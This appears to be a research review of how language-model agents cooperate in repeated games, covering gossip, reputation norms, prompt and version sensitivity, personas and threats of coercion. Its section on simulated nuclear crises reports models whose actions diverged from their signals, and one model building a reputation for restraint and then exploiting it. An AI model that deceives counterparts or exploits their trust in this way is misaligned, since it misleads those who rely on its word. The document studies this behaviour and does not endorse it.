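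Without messages, helping can't benefit the donor, because nobody who might reward it ever finds out. With truthful messages, a donor who helps pays the cost c now, receives the benefit b in the next round, pays c again in the round after, and so on. If γ is the weight on each following round, this is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

Helping is therefore worthwhile when γ is at least c/b, if refusing means that nobody will help the donor again.

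The paper's proof of this result runs into Cara's problem. In its proposed equilibrium, donors refuse anyone who has ever been the subject of a "defect" report, and recipients report only the donor's action. A donor who refuses a defector therefore gets a "defect" report too and loses all future help. When γ is above c/b, that donor would rather help the defector, so the threat of punishment is not credible. For games in which everyone can see every action, the paper avoids this problem with a harsher rule, under which everyone stops helping everyone after any defection. With gossip, that rule would give recipients a reason to lie, because they would lose all future help if they reported a defection but not if they hid it.

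The experiment used eight models, mostly from 2025, with γ set at 0.99. The table gives the share of decisions in which donors helped when the prompt described a game without a fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
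| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Results for the last three models varied widely between runs, which their averages don't show. When the prompt gave the game a known length, the models that the study classes as reasoning models mostly refused to help even when gossip was possible, as backward induction predicts, while some of the others kept helping. Cooperation generally rose with γ, especially among the reasoning models. This matches theory, whereas CoopEval found the opposite trend.

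When one agent always defected and never sent messages, the others helped it less as they gained experience with it. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents earned more than the two colluders, because they compared the messages with their own experience.

### Why gossip seems to work better than records

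Unlike CoopEval's records, a gossip message contains a judgement as well as a fact. An agent that reads that someone "selfishly refused to help a generous player" does not have to work this out from a list of matches. In a test that supports this explanation, the researchers allowed only a 1 or a 0 instead of a written message, and cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even when told this, several models cooperated less than they had with written messages.

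However, the two studies differ in several other ways that could also explain the gap:

- The gossip study used γ = 0.99, while CoopEval used δ = 0.8, so future rounds mattered more.
- Its prompts called the agents "far-sighted" and asked them to consider whether deviating would improve their total payoff. They also stressed that messages would stay in the log permanently. CoopEval's prompt mentioned only that future partners would see the model's actions and might respond to them.
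- The gossip study reports its results by model, so each group probably consisted of copies of a single model. CoopEval mixed six models, including some that often defected first.
- The scores in the gossip study imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor, which left little time for distrust to build up.

Also, the table compares gossip only with no information. This is good evidence that a public source of information can produce cooperation among these models, but it doesn't show how much better gossip is than a clear record of actions. Testing both in the same game with the same mixture of models would settle much of this.

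### Models as judges of other people's conduct

A player must decide what counts as good conduct before it can use reputations. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested this judgment separately from play. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. Each description stated whether the recipient had a good or bad reputation, and the model had to call the donor "good" or "bad".

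The researchers compared the answers with four well-known norms. They then simulated a population of 100 players who all adopted the same judgements and gradually copied whichever strategies earned more. The last column gives the share of encounters in which players helped when they all agreed on one another's reputations.

| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation in the simulation |
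|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | About 51% |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | About 75% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | About 24% |
| Stern-Judging | Bad | Good | About 96% |

Under all four norms, it is good to help a good person and bad to refuse one. Every model except the small Llama 2 7B judged these cases the same way. The models disagreed about conduct towards people with bad reputations, which is what Ann has to judge. Cara's refusal to help Bob counts against her under Image Score but not under Simple Standing. Most models fell between these two norms, approving of anyone who helped but differing about refusals.

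In most families, newer and larger models were closer to Simple Standing and so more willing to excuse a justified refusal. But the models tested are now fairly old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are among the newest. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern-Judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed very consistently near Image Score, while the judgements of Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B varied a good deal with the names, wording and situation in the prompt. Nearly all the models judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background the names suggested.

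The best norm depends on whether observers share their opinions of other players or form them separately. If they form them separately, two observers may disagree about whether Bob is bad, and under Stern-Judging they will then also disagree about Cara. These disagreements multiply, and in the simulation cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm supported only moderate cooperation, but that cooperation held up much better with private opinions because the norm mostly ignores the recipient's reputation.

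Pires and colleagues also told some models that their goal was to maximise cooperation. All the models they report on moved towards Image Score. This shift makes sense when opinions are private, but when reputations are shared, Image Score would support less cooperation in the simulation than Simple Standing or Stern-Judging.

These are judgements about stories, and the simulated players followed a model's opinions but were not models themselves. Still, many of the models could take account of a recipient's bad reputation when the prompt stated it in a single word. The newer models in CoopEval had to infer reputation from a nested history, and they cooperated no better with that history than without it. Along with the results on gossip, this suggests that models may find it harder to judge a player's reputation from a history than to act on a reputation they are given, although no study has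 tested both steps in the same models.

### Building a reputation of one's own

Models readily withhold cooperation from players with a bad reputation. In CoopEval, they nearly always defected against recent defectors, and in the gossip study, agents gradually stopped helping the one that never helped anyone. A good reputation helps less reliably. In CoopEval, models cooperated less with players who had a good reputation than with players who had no record.

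A model can act on other players' records without caring about its own. The opening round is a better test of whether it cares, because there is no record to respond to and a self-interested player has reason to cooperate mainly for its future reputation. Most models failed this test in CoopEval's public goods game and traveller's dilemma. In the gossip study, agents that cooperated often wrote that helping would earn them a good name and bring help later, and most models never helped when there was no gossip. But introducing gossip both exposed the agent's own conduct and gave it information about everyone else's. Showing a model other players' records while hiding its own, and then doing the reverse, would separate the two effects.

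Even the successful reputations in these experiments belonged to one agent and lasted for only one short game. They were also reputations for helping rather than for resisting threats. If a company runs thousands of copies of a model, a counterpart may judge each copy by what the others have done, and an individual copy may have no information about what that was.

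## How far behaviour depends on the prompt, the developer and the model version

A player's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour only if the disposition behind it persists. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights and its prompt. Whoever runs the model can change either between deals, and the counterpart usually sees neither. An agent that retaliated once and then forgave last month may have a new sentence in its prompt this month, or may run on a newer model under the same name.

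### Nine added sentences

To test how easily a single sentence can change a model's strategy, Pal and colleagues repeated their five questions nine times, adding a different sentence to the baseline prompt each time. Each cell in the table shows how many times out of 50 the model cooperated in round one, and how many times out of 50 it cooperated right after being exploited.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
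|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 0 | 41, 0 | 50, 0 | 50, 0 | 50, 13 |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 50, 0 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 7, 0 | 11, 0 |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |
| "Think about winning" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 49, 0 | 50, 0 |
| "Play like a pro" | 50, 0 | 42, 0 | 49, 0 | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |
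| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | 50, 50 | 50, 2 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 4 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | 50, 0 | 50, 40 | 50, 26 | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | 50, 0 | 50, 48 | 50, 3 | 50, 1 | 50, 0 |
| "Be a saint" | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 0 |

Under the instruction to exploit, none of the five models cooperated after any outcome, although GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B still opened with cooperation in a few trials. "Be a saint" made four models cooperate in every trial of every situation. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which forgave 13 betrayals when no sentence was added to the prompt and none when told to be a saint.

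Adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt changed Claude Sonnet 4 from playing Forgiver to defecting in all 250 trials, even though the baseline prompt already describes the final reward as the total number of points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o also always defected except after mutual cooperation, when they cooperated 12 and 15 times respectively. Defecting this much is often a poor way to maximise points: two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would each earn 3 points a round under the baseline prompt, but only 1 with the extra sentence. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept cooperating in round one and after mutual cooperation, which makes more sense for a self-interested player who expects a long game. The other three models may have taken the sentence as a request to be selfish, without calculating which play would earn the most.

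Retaliation was much more stable than cooperation. With a competitive or neutral sentence, no model cooperated after a betrayal. The cooperative sentences weakened retaliation in some models, sometimes in ways their author might not intend. "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" prohibits taking advantage of others but doesn't require tolerating exploitation. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o nevertheless cooperated after every betrayal, so a constant defector would earn 5 points a round from them. GPT-5 forgave 30 of 50 betrayals and always cooperated after mutual defection. Against that strategy, a constant defector would average about 3.9 points a round, more than the 3 from cooperating.

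The other player would notice some of these changes quickly. If a model has switched to constant defection, cooperating in round one earns the other player 1 point less than defecting would, and they can defect from then on. Other changes would stay hidden until cooperation broke down. With "Think about winning" in its prompt, for example, GPT-5 still cooperated in nearly every first round and always after mutual cooperation. But the number of times it cooperated fell from 50 to 19 after mutual defection, and from 27 to 7 after it had exploited the other player.

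These effects may be larger than an ordinary business prompt would produce. In every request, the system prompt (separate text that sets up the model) included an instruction to "follow specified goals". The rest of the prompt was short, and a sentence about goals probably has less effect among several pages of other instructions.

### Why Claude models defect in one study and cooperate in another

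Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in the single-round games of *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues. In Affonso's experiments, it cooperated 69.0% of the time, and three other large Claude models cooperated at similar rates. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own total points, whereas Affonso described the game in his prompts but gave no such instruction. He planned to vary the stated goal, but did so only on a small scale, if at all.

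The instruction may explain the difference between the two studies' results, since a similar one had a strong effect on Claude Sonnet 4, but the games also differed in length, which could explain some of it. Pal and colleagues' results help separate the two explanations.

| | Single round | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| **No instruction to maximise points** | Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated | Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated in round one, and larger Claude models cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's games |
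| **Instruction to maximise points** | Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected | Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated, but the six models in *CoopEval* mostly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma |

Claude Sonnet 4 defected in single-round games even without the instruction, so the length of the game alone could explain the difference. Tewolde and colleagues also gave the instruction in their repeated games, and models with a fixed partner still achieved 77% of the possible gain from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The length of the game therefore probably matters more here than the instruction.

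The results in the bottom right cell still conflict. Claude Sonnet 4 had to answer with a single letter, whereas the models in *CoopEval* could reason first, which may have helped them work out that cooperation can serve a selfish goal. Most of those models were also newer than Claude Sonnet 4. Testing one current model in all four cells, with and without written reasoning, would show which of these differences matters.

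### Developers and generations

The 25 models Affonso tested had average cooperation rates from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). He reports that OpenAI's models became less cooperative over successive generations, falling from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The next table separates his figures by product line, so each row compares models of roughly the same class.

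| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 mini 38.5%, GPT-5 mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
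| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, but its larger ones show no steady decline. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3 and not clearly less than GPT-4.1. Affonso did not test the full GPT-5. Among Google's models, cooperation rose only in the Flash line. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The larger Claude models were the only ones that barely changed between versions.

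The paper's most striking figure, a 33-fold fall in cooperation between OpenAI models, compares a mini model with a nano model. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but his figures imply that defection rises from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double. Cooperation falls to about an eighth of its earlier rate, which is still a serious change for anyone relying on the older model's reputation.

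Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but the table he cites contains only averages and ranges. In a rough check using his published rates for individual models, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation among the 25 models. Sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes as the developers' would account for 25% on average. Dividing them into the nine larger models and the sixteen mostly cheaper ones accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% for a random division. Model size could therefore be as useful a predictor as the developer.

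However, the two sets of models also faced different opponents, because only the cheaper ones played one another. Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents cooperated in about half of rounds and Claude Opus 4.6's in 72%. If Haiku had faced opponents as cooperative as Opus's and responded to them as it did to its own, its cooperation rate would have been about 14 percentage points higher, closing nearly half of the gap between the two models. This is probably an upper estimate, because a cooperative player draws more cooperation from partners who reciprocate.

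The cheaper models all played under the same conditions, so the trends in the mini, nano and Flash lines are more reliable. Two of these models also had versions that reasoned at length before answering, but this hardly changed how often they cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5%.

These rates pool ten games, although one of Affonso's figures labels them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma alone. In one of the ten, players decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, and it is not obvious which choice is cooperative. The rates also vary widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6's rate averaged 71.5% across 72 trials, with a standard deviation of 33.6 percentage points, so the average is a poor predictor of its rate in any particular game.

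The study is a single-author preprint. Its methods section lists 54,560 trials for one of the two sets of experiments, but the whole dataset contains only 51,906. The larger number may be the planned total. Affonso suggests that the differences come from how developers train their models after the initial training on text, but he acknowledges that he cannot identify the cause from his data.

### The same game in another language

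In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) changed the language of the prompt but kept the incentives the same, to test whether models respond to more than the payoffs. They used FAIRGAME, a program that runs the same game with different models and languages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in English and Vietnamese and knew when the game would end.

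The researchers multiplied all the payoffs by 0.1, 1 or 10. Scaling does not change which strategy earns the most, so a player who only maximised points would play the same way at every scale. They also ran a three-player public goods game in which the program multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9.

Huynh and colleagues report that cooperation varied with the size of the payoffs and that models defected more near the end of the games. The prompt's language sometimes made as much difference as the choice of model. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, describe a similar finding by Proverbio and colleagues (2025), who tested four models from the same period in five languages. English prompts produced more cooperation than Arabic or Mandarin ones.

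The FAIRGAME study's labels for the two moves don't match its payoff table. In the table, two players who both choose option A get 6 each, and a player who chooses A alone gets nothing, so A must be cooperation. But the text describes A as defection, and the researchers coded it that way in their analysis. If the models saw the payoffs in the table, the reported cooperation and defection rates are swapped. Differences between languages would remain, but a reported shift towards defection would actually be a shift towards cooperation.

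Huynh and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise four strategies from sequences of moves: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. They applied it to the models' games and found that the inferred strategies differed by model and language. The classifier had no label for grim trigger, so it would have given a grim trigger player one of the other four.

### Personas

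A company may give its agent a character as well as a goal. Leon and colleagues wrote 20 personas, each with a name, an age and a short background. One "forgives easily", one is always focused on profit, and another retaliates if betrayed. Four small open models (Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B) played each persona at two temperature settings, making 160 games.

The game was a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and with choices called "split" and "steal". In each of 15 rounds, the two players exchanged remarks in European Portuguese and then chose at the same time. The partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, whose prompt set its conversational style but gave it no goal.

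Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 split in every round of most games. The trusting and dutiful personas accounted for only 16 of each model's 40 games, so both models must also have split in every round with some of the suspicious, anxious or self-interested personas. The two Gemma models varied more. Gemma 3 often played like win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger at the lower temperature and more like tit-for-tat at the higher. How much a persona matters therefore seems to depend on the model.

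Leon and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to group the personas by personality traits. The "Prosocial" and "Principled" groups cooperated most consistently, while personas in the "Analytical" group were more likely to exploit their partners. But the Analytical group contained only two personas, one emotionally detached and the other fond of risk, so this result could easily reflect those two descriptions. The Principled group included a competitive athlete who always wants to be ahead.

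The experiment provides little evidence about whether a persona changes retaliation. GPT-4.1 mini rarely exploited its partner, so the vengeful character had few betrayals to avenge. The conversation could also have affected the choices independently of the persona. Players tended to split when the talk was about friendship and to steal when it was about money or revenge.

Older models also responded to assigned roles. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2025), as described by Pal and colleagues, Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 roles such as community organiser or ruthless equities trader. The model cooperated most in altruistic roles and least in competitive ones.

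### Strategies written in advance

An operator can make a model's behaviour less dependent on the prompt by having the model write its strategy before play begins. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. According to Pal and colleagues, Willis and Du's team asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, neutral or cooperative attitude. The model then turned its description into a Python program, which played against the other programs. Programs that scored well were copied until one attitude had taken over the population.

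Aggressive strategies rarely took over. They did better when GPT-4o wrote them from a prompt in the language of game theory, because with that wording it was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at designing aggressive strategies. Neutral and cooperative instructions led to similar play, either because the models struggled to tell the two attitudes apart or because they leaned towards cooperation unless told otherwise. When moves could go wrong by accident, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies fell into mutual defection more often.

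The instructions still influenced which strategy the model wrote. But once the program is written, later changes to the prompt cannot affect it, and a counterpart allowed to read it can work out what it will do after a betrayal. The models in this experiment are from 2024, so newer ones may write quite different programs.

### Which generations these studies cover

The newest models in Affonso's dataset are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested the later GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but in a group game where a player could not single out a defector. Neither study measures how later Claude, GPT or Gemini models respond to betrayal in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The older results do not reliably predict how those models would behave, since cooperation fell by about 20 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and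 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

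## Whether a model could be known for refusing coerced deals

A company that lets a model negotiate for it would like other parties to believe that threats against the model do not work. In a coerced deal, one side agrees only because the other threatens harm it would otherwise have no reason to inflict. For example, a supplier might threaten to run a smear campaign unless the buyer pays more. Walking away from a low price is not coercion, because the supplier would rather sell elsewhere than accept it.

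### What a refusal costs and what it can buy

In a simple threat game, a threatener demands an amount d from a victim. If the victim refuses, the threatener can harm the victim by h, but loses c by doing so. The examples below use d = 4, h = 10 and c = 2.

| Outcome | Victim | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Victim pays | −4 | 4 |
| Victim refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −10 | −2 |
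| Victim refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

If the threatener is certain to carry out the threat, refusing costs the victim 6 points more than paying. A self-interested victim therefore pays in a single encounter. But if the same demand returns in every round, always paying costs

4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ).

Suppose that one refusal deters all later demands. Refusing then costs 10 once, which is cheaper when 10 < 4/(1 − δ), or

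δ > (h − d)/h = (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6.

A threatener can raise this threshold by threatening more harm. With the same demand and h = 40, δ has to be above 0.9.

The demands may not stop after one refusal. If they stop only after N refusals, the condition becomes δᴺ > 0.6, so δ must exceed about 0.77 for two refusals and 0.90 for five. If each refusal instead has a probability π of ending the demands, refusing loses less than giving in when π > (h − d)(1 − δ)/(dδ). With δ = 0.8, π must exceed 37.5%.

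The threatener may also be bluffing, because it would lose 2 points by carrying out the threat and gain nothing in that round. A victim who thinks the chance of harm is below 40% should refuse even in a single encounter, because the expected harm is then less than the 4 points demanded.

However, a threatener who expects more rounds also has a reputation to protect. Suppose that carrying out one threat would make the victim pay in every later round, while backing down would mean never being paid. Carrying it out is then worthwhile if 4δ/(1 − δ) > 2, or δ > 1/3. With δ = 0.8, both sides have reason to hold out if each expects the other to give in after one round. If both are wrong, the victim suffers the harm and the threatener suffers the loss from inflicting it, possibly many times.

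### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten examined a similar problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Sharing earns the chain more in any one town, but a few price wars might scare off the remaining competitors.

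If every threatener is certain to carry out its threat, the victim in the threat game is in the same position as the chain. Refusing corresponds to a price war and paying to sharing. If 20 threateners come in turn, the victim loses 80 points by paying them all, but 30 by refusing the first three and then being left alone.

Backward induction leads to the opposite advice. Refusing the last of the 20 demands cannot deter anyone, so the victim gives in, and by the same reasoning it gives in to the other 19. Selten accepted the logic but wrote that he would follow the deterrence strategy himself, which is why he called the result a paradox.

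Two 1982 papers offered an answer: *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both rely on the kind of small doubt that can sustain cooperation in a long prisoner's dilemma. If threateners see even a small chance that the victim will refuse whatever the consequences, an ordinary victim has reason to refuse early demands, because giving in once would reveal that it isn't committed to refusing. Threateners can foresee this, so they make no threats while many rounds remain. Near the end, the ordinary victim has less reason to protect its reputation and may give in.

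*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, shows more generally that a sufficiently patient player can secure almost as much as it would get by publicly committing to its best fixed action. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, provided that each opponent plays only once, sees what happened before, and assigns some probability to the player really being committed to that action.

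The threat game shows why this works:

1. A threatener gains 4 points if the victim pays and loses 2 if it refuses. It therefore makes a demand only if it thinks the chance of refusal is at most 2/3.
2. Let p be the threateners' estimate of the chance that the victim is committed to refusing. If they gave refusal a chance of at most 2/3 and the victim refuses, Bayes' rule multiplies p by at least 1.5.
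3. If p starts at 1%, it can grow this way at most 11 times, because a twelfth increase would take it above 100%.

A victim who always refuses therefore faces at most 11 demands, however long the game lasts. It loses at most 110 points in total, which is less than it would lose by giving in for 28 rounds. The earlier condition becomes δ¹¹ > 0.6, so refusing is certain to lose less than giving in if δ is above about 0.955.

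The guarantee is weaker against a single threatener that returns every round. That threatener may accept some losses to test the victim, because it would collect any later payments itself. The same is true of a large company that deals with one agent for years.

### Refusing when nobody will find out

A victim may refuse a coerced deal to protect its reputation, or because refusing such deals is its fixed policy. Both kinds of victim refuse as long as many demands may follow. They differ when facing one last demand that no future counterpart will ever learn about, backed by a threat that the threatener is certain to carry out. A victim that cares only about its reputation gives up 4, since by refusing it would lose 10 and deter nobody, while a victim with a fixed policy still refuses.

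A fixed policy of refusing can help even without future rounds, but only if threateners can detect it in advance. Suppose that a threatener predicts whether a victim would pay, is right with probability a, and threatens only those it expects to pay. A victim that always pays loses 4a on average, and one that always refuses loses 10(1 − a). Refusing is better if a is above 10/14, or about 71%. Below that, the refuser is threatened by mistake too often.

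Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to follow a policy of refusing coerced deals once a threat arrives. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. It readily supports refusing in order to protect a reputation, because refusing now deters later threats. A victim who follows this approach accepts harm only when they expect something in return, but a threatener who understands this can wait for the last round or make the threat in secret.

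Derek Parfit discussed a threat of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's family unless he opens a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him. Parfit thought that taking the drug is rational even though the man acts irrationally under its influence, so it can be rational to acquire a disposition that leads to irrational acts.

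Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They argue that an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in the mind of anyone predicting it. In one of their examples, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly makes a threat only if the victim would pay. An agent that would refuse never receives the threat, so refusing is rational.

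The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2018 that being the kind of person who rarely gets threatened is little comfort to someone who has already received a threat. That person can either pay a small amount or suffer a much larger harm. The objection is strongest when the threatener predicted the target's response badly or didn't try to predict it. Threateners can also adopt a fixed policy of carrying out every threat, even when doing so hurts them. If such a threatener meets someone who always refuses, both sides lose.

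The disagreement matters less to a developer than to a victim, because the developer chooses the agent's disposition before anyone makes a threat. Parfit's argument and functional decision theory both support giving the agent a policy of refusal if counterparts can detect it reliably. They differ on how to describe the refusal itself.

The last-encounter test would be hard to run on a language model. An experimenter can tell the model that nobody will ever learn the outcome, but the experimenter will read the answer, and the model may not treat the claim as true. The closest existing evidence is that GPT-4 accepted nearly every last-round offer in Guo's ultimatum games, as a player concerned only with reputation would. Some Claude models did cooperate in last rounds, but cooperating does not require accepting harm from a threatener, as refusing a threat can.

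### Threats between models in simulated nuclear crises

There is little direct evidence on how models handle repeated threats. The most detailed comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

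Each turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. It picked the action from 30 verbal descriptions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000 but hid the numbers from the models. The prompt included the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns and a longer record of major deceptions.

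The table shows how often each model's action was within 50 points of its signal, and how its opponents rated it. "Signals" refers to whether a model's recent actions matched its words, and "resolve" to whether it followed through on its stated aims.

| Model | Action matched signal | Signals rated highly credible | Signals rated not credible | Resolve rated highly credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
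| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 51% | 8% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 52% | 9% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% | 26% |

The ratings roughly followed the models' conduct, so the models could use a record of past signals to judge an opponent. But a model with a good average could be much less reliable at some levels of action than at others. Claude Sonnet 4 matched its signals in 84% of its low-level actions, but went further than it had signalled in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. Payne appears to group these figures by the action taken, which probably exaggerates the pattern, since the most extreme actions are the most likely to exceed any signal. Even so, opponents who trusted Claude because of its conduct at low stakes were often wrong when the stakes rose. Similarly, a model that has refused only small demands may not refuse a large one.

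GPT-5.2 shows that a credible model can still be easy to coerce. Opponents believed that its actions would match its statements, but in games without a deadline, both were usually restrained. Payne found that opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond strongly. A reputation for refusal requires counterparts to believe specifically that the model will refuse even when refusing leaves it worse off.

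### What changed under a deadline

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for 40. The next table gives each model's wins against the other two models.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The median of GPT-5.2's most extreme action per game rose from 175, the value for moving battlefield nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which is between the values for threatening cities and giving a final warning. Its opponents did not anticipate this. In two games, just before GPT-5.2 launched a major nuclear escalation, Gemini 3 Flash cited GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it had threatened.

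Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), describes the models as building reputations and then exploiting them. Claude Sonnet 4's written reasoning supports this, since in one case it wrote that a sudden escalation would exploit the opponent's expectation of restraint. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker. In the game Payne describes in most detail, its final signal matched the action it chose, and a simulated accident then made the action more extreme. It may have changed its behaviour only because it was about to lose.

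These deadlines are also a poor test of what happens to a reputation as a game nears its end. A deadline ruled out later turns, but it also made a territorial loss final, and the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them. In one, each side was told that its opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

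### Why no model gave way

No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The mildest action they took was returning their forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. A reputation for refusal would need this kind of firmness, but the design of the game encouraged it. The prompts included warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack, and in some cases that defeat would destroy the state. Under the rules, whichever side took the more extreme action also gained territory, so a concession automatically lost ground. A model that follows its instructions would rarely concede under these conditions, even if it would concede in a commercial dispute.

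Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as actual strikes. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents, but he gives no comparable rate for turns without a nuclear threat. If opponents de-escalated after only 10% of ordinary military actions, for example, the threats would have had a substantial effect.

The timing of signals weakens the test further. Both sides chose their signals and actions at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the next turn, along with the other's action. In the threat game, a victim hears the demand before deciding whether to pay. These models could do that only when a conditional threat carried over from an earlier turn.

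It's also unclear how often the models went from threatening nuclear strikes to launching them. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the 95% figure for threats. Payne gives it once for games in which both sides signalled nuclear action and elsewhere for games in which someone used battlefield nuclear weapons.

With only 21 games, one or two unusual ones could change many of these results. For example, Payne argues that high mutual credibility can speed up conflict, because two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rated each other as credible and finished their game in 7 turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, and their game lasted the full 40 turns. The setting is also very different from most uses of these models. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*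 (2026), that nobody is handing a chatbot control of missiles, although militaries already use models to advise human strategists.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that when model-based agents negotiated over scheduling, talks that ended without a deal largely cancelled out the gains from coercion. This hints that threats can hurt the side that makes them.

### What a reputation for refusal would require

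A model-based agent would need four things to be credibly known for refusing coerced deals. The experiments so far support some of them better than others.

- **Visible past refusals.** Models do use records of how others behaved, but no experiment has given them a record of threats refused and harm suffered.
- **A recognisable identity across copies and versions.** The reputations tested so far each belonged to a single agent.
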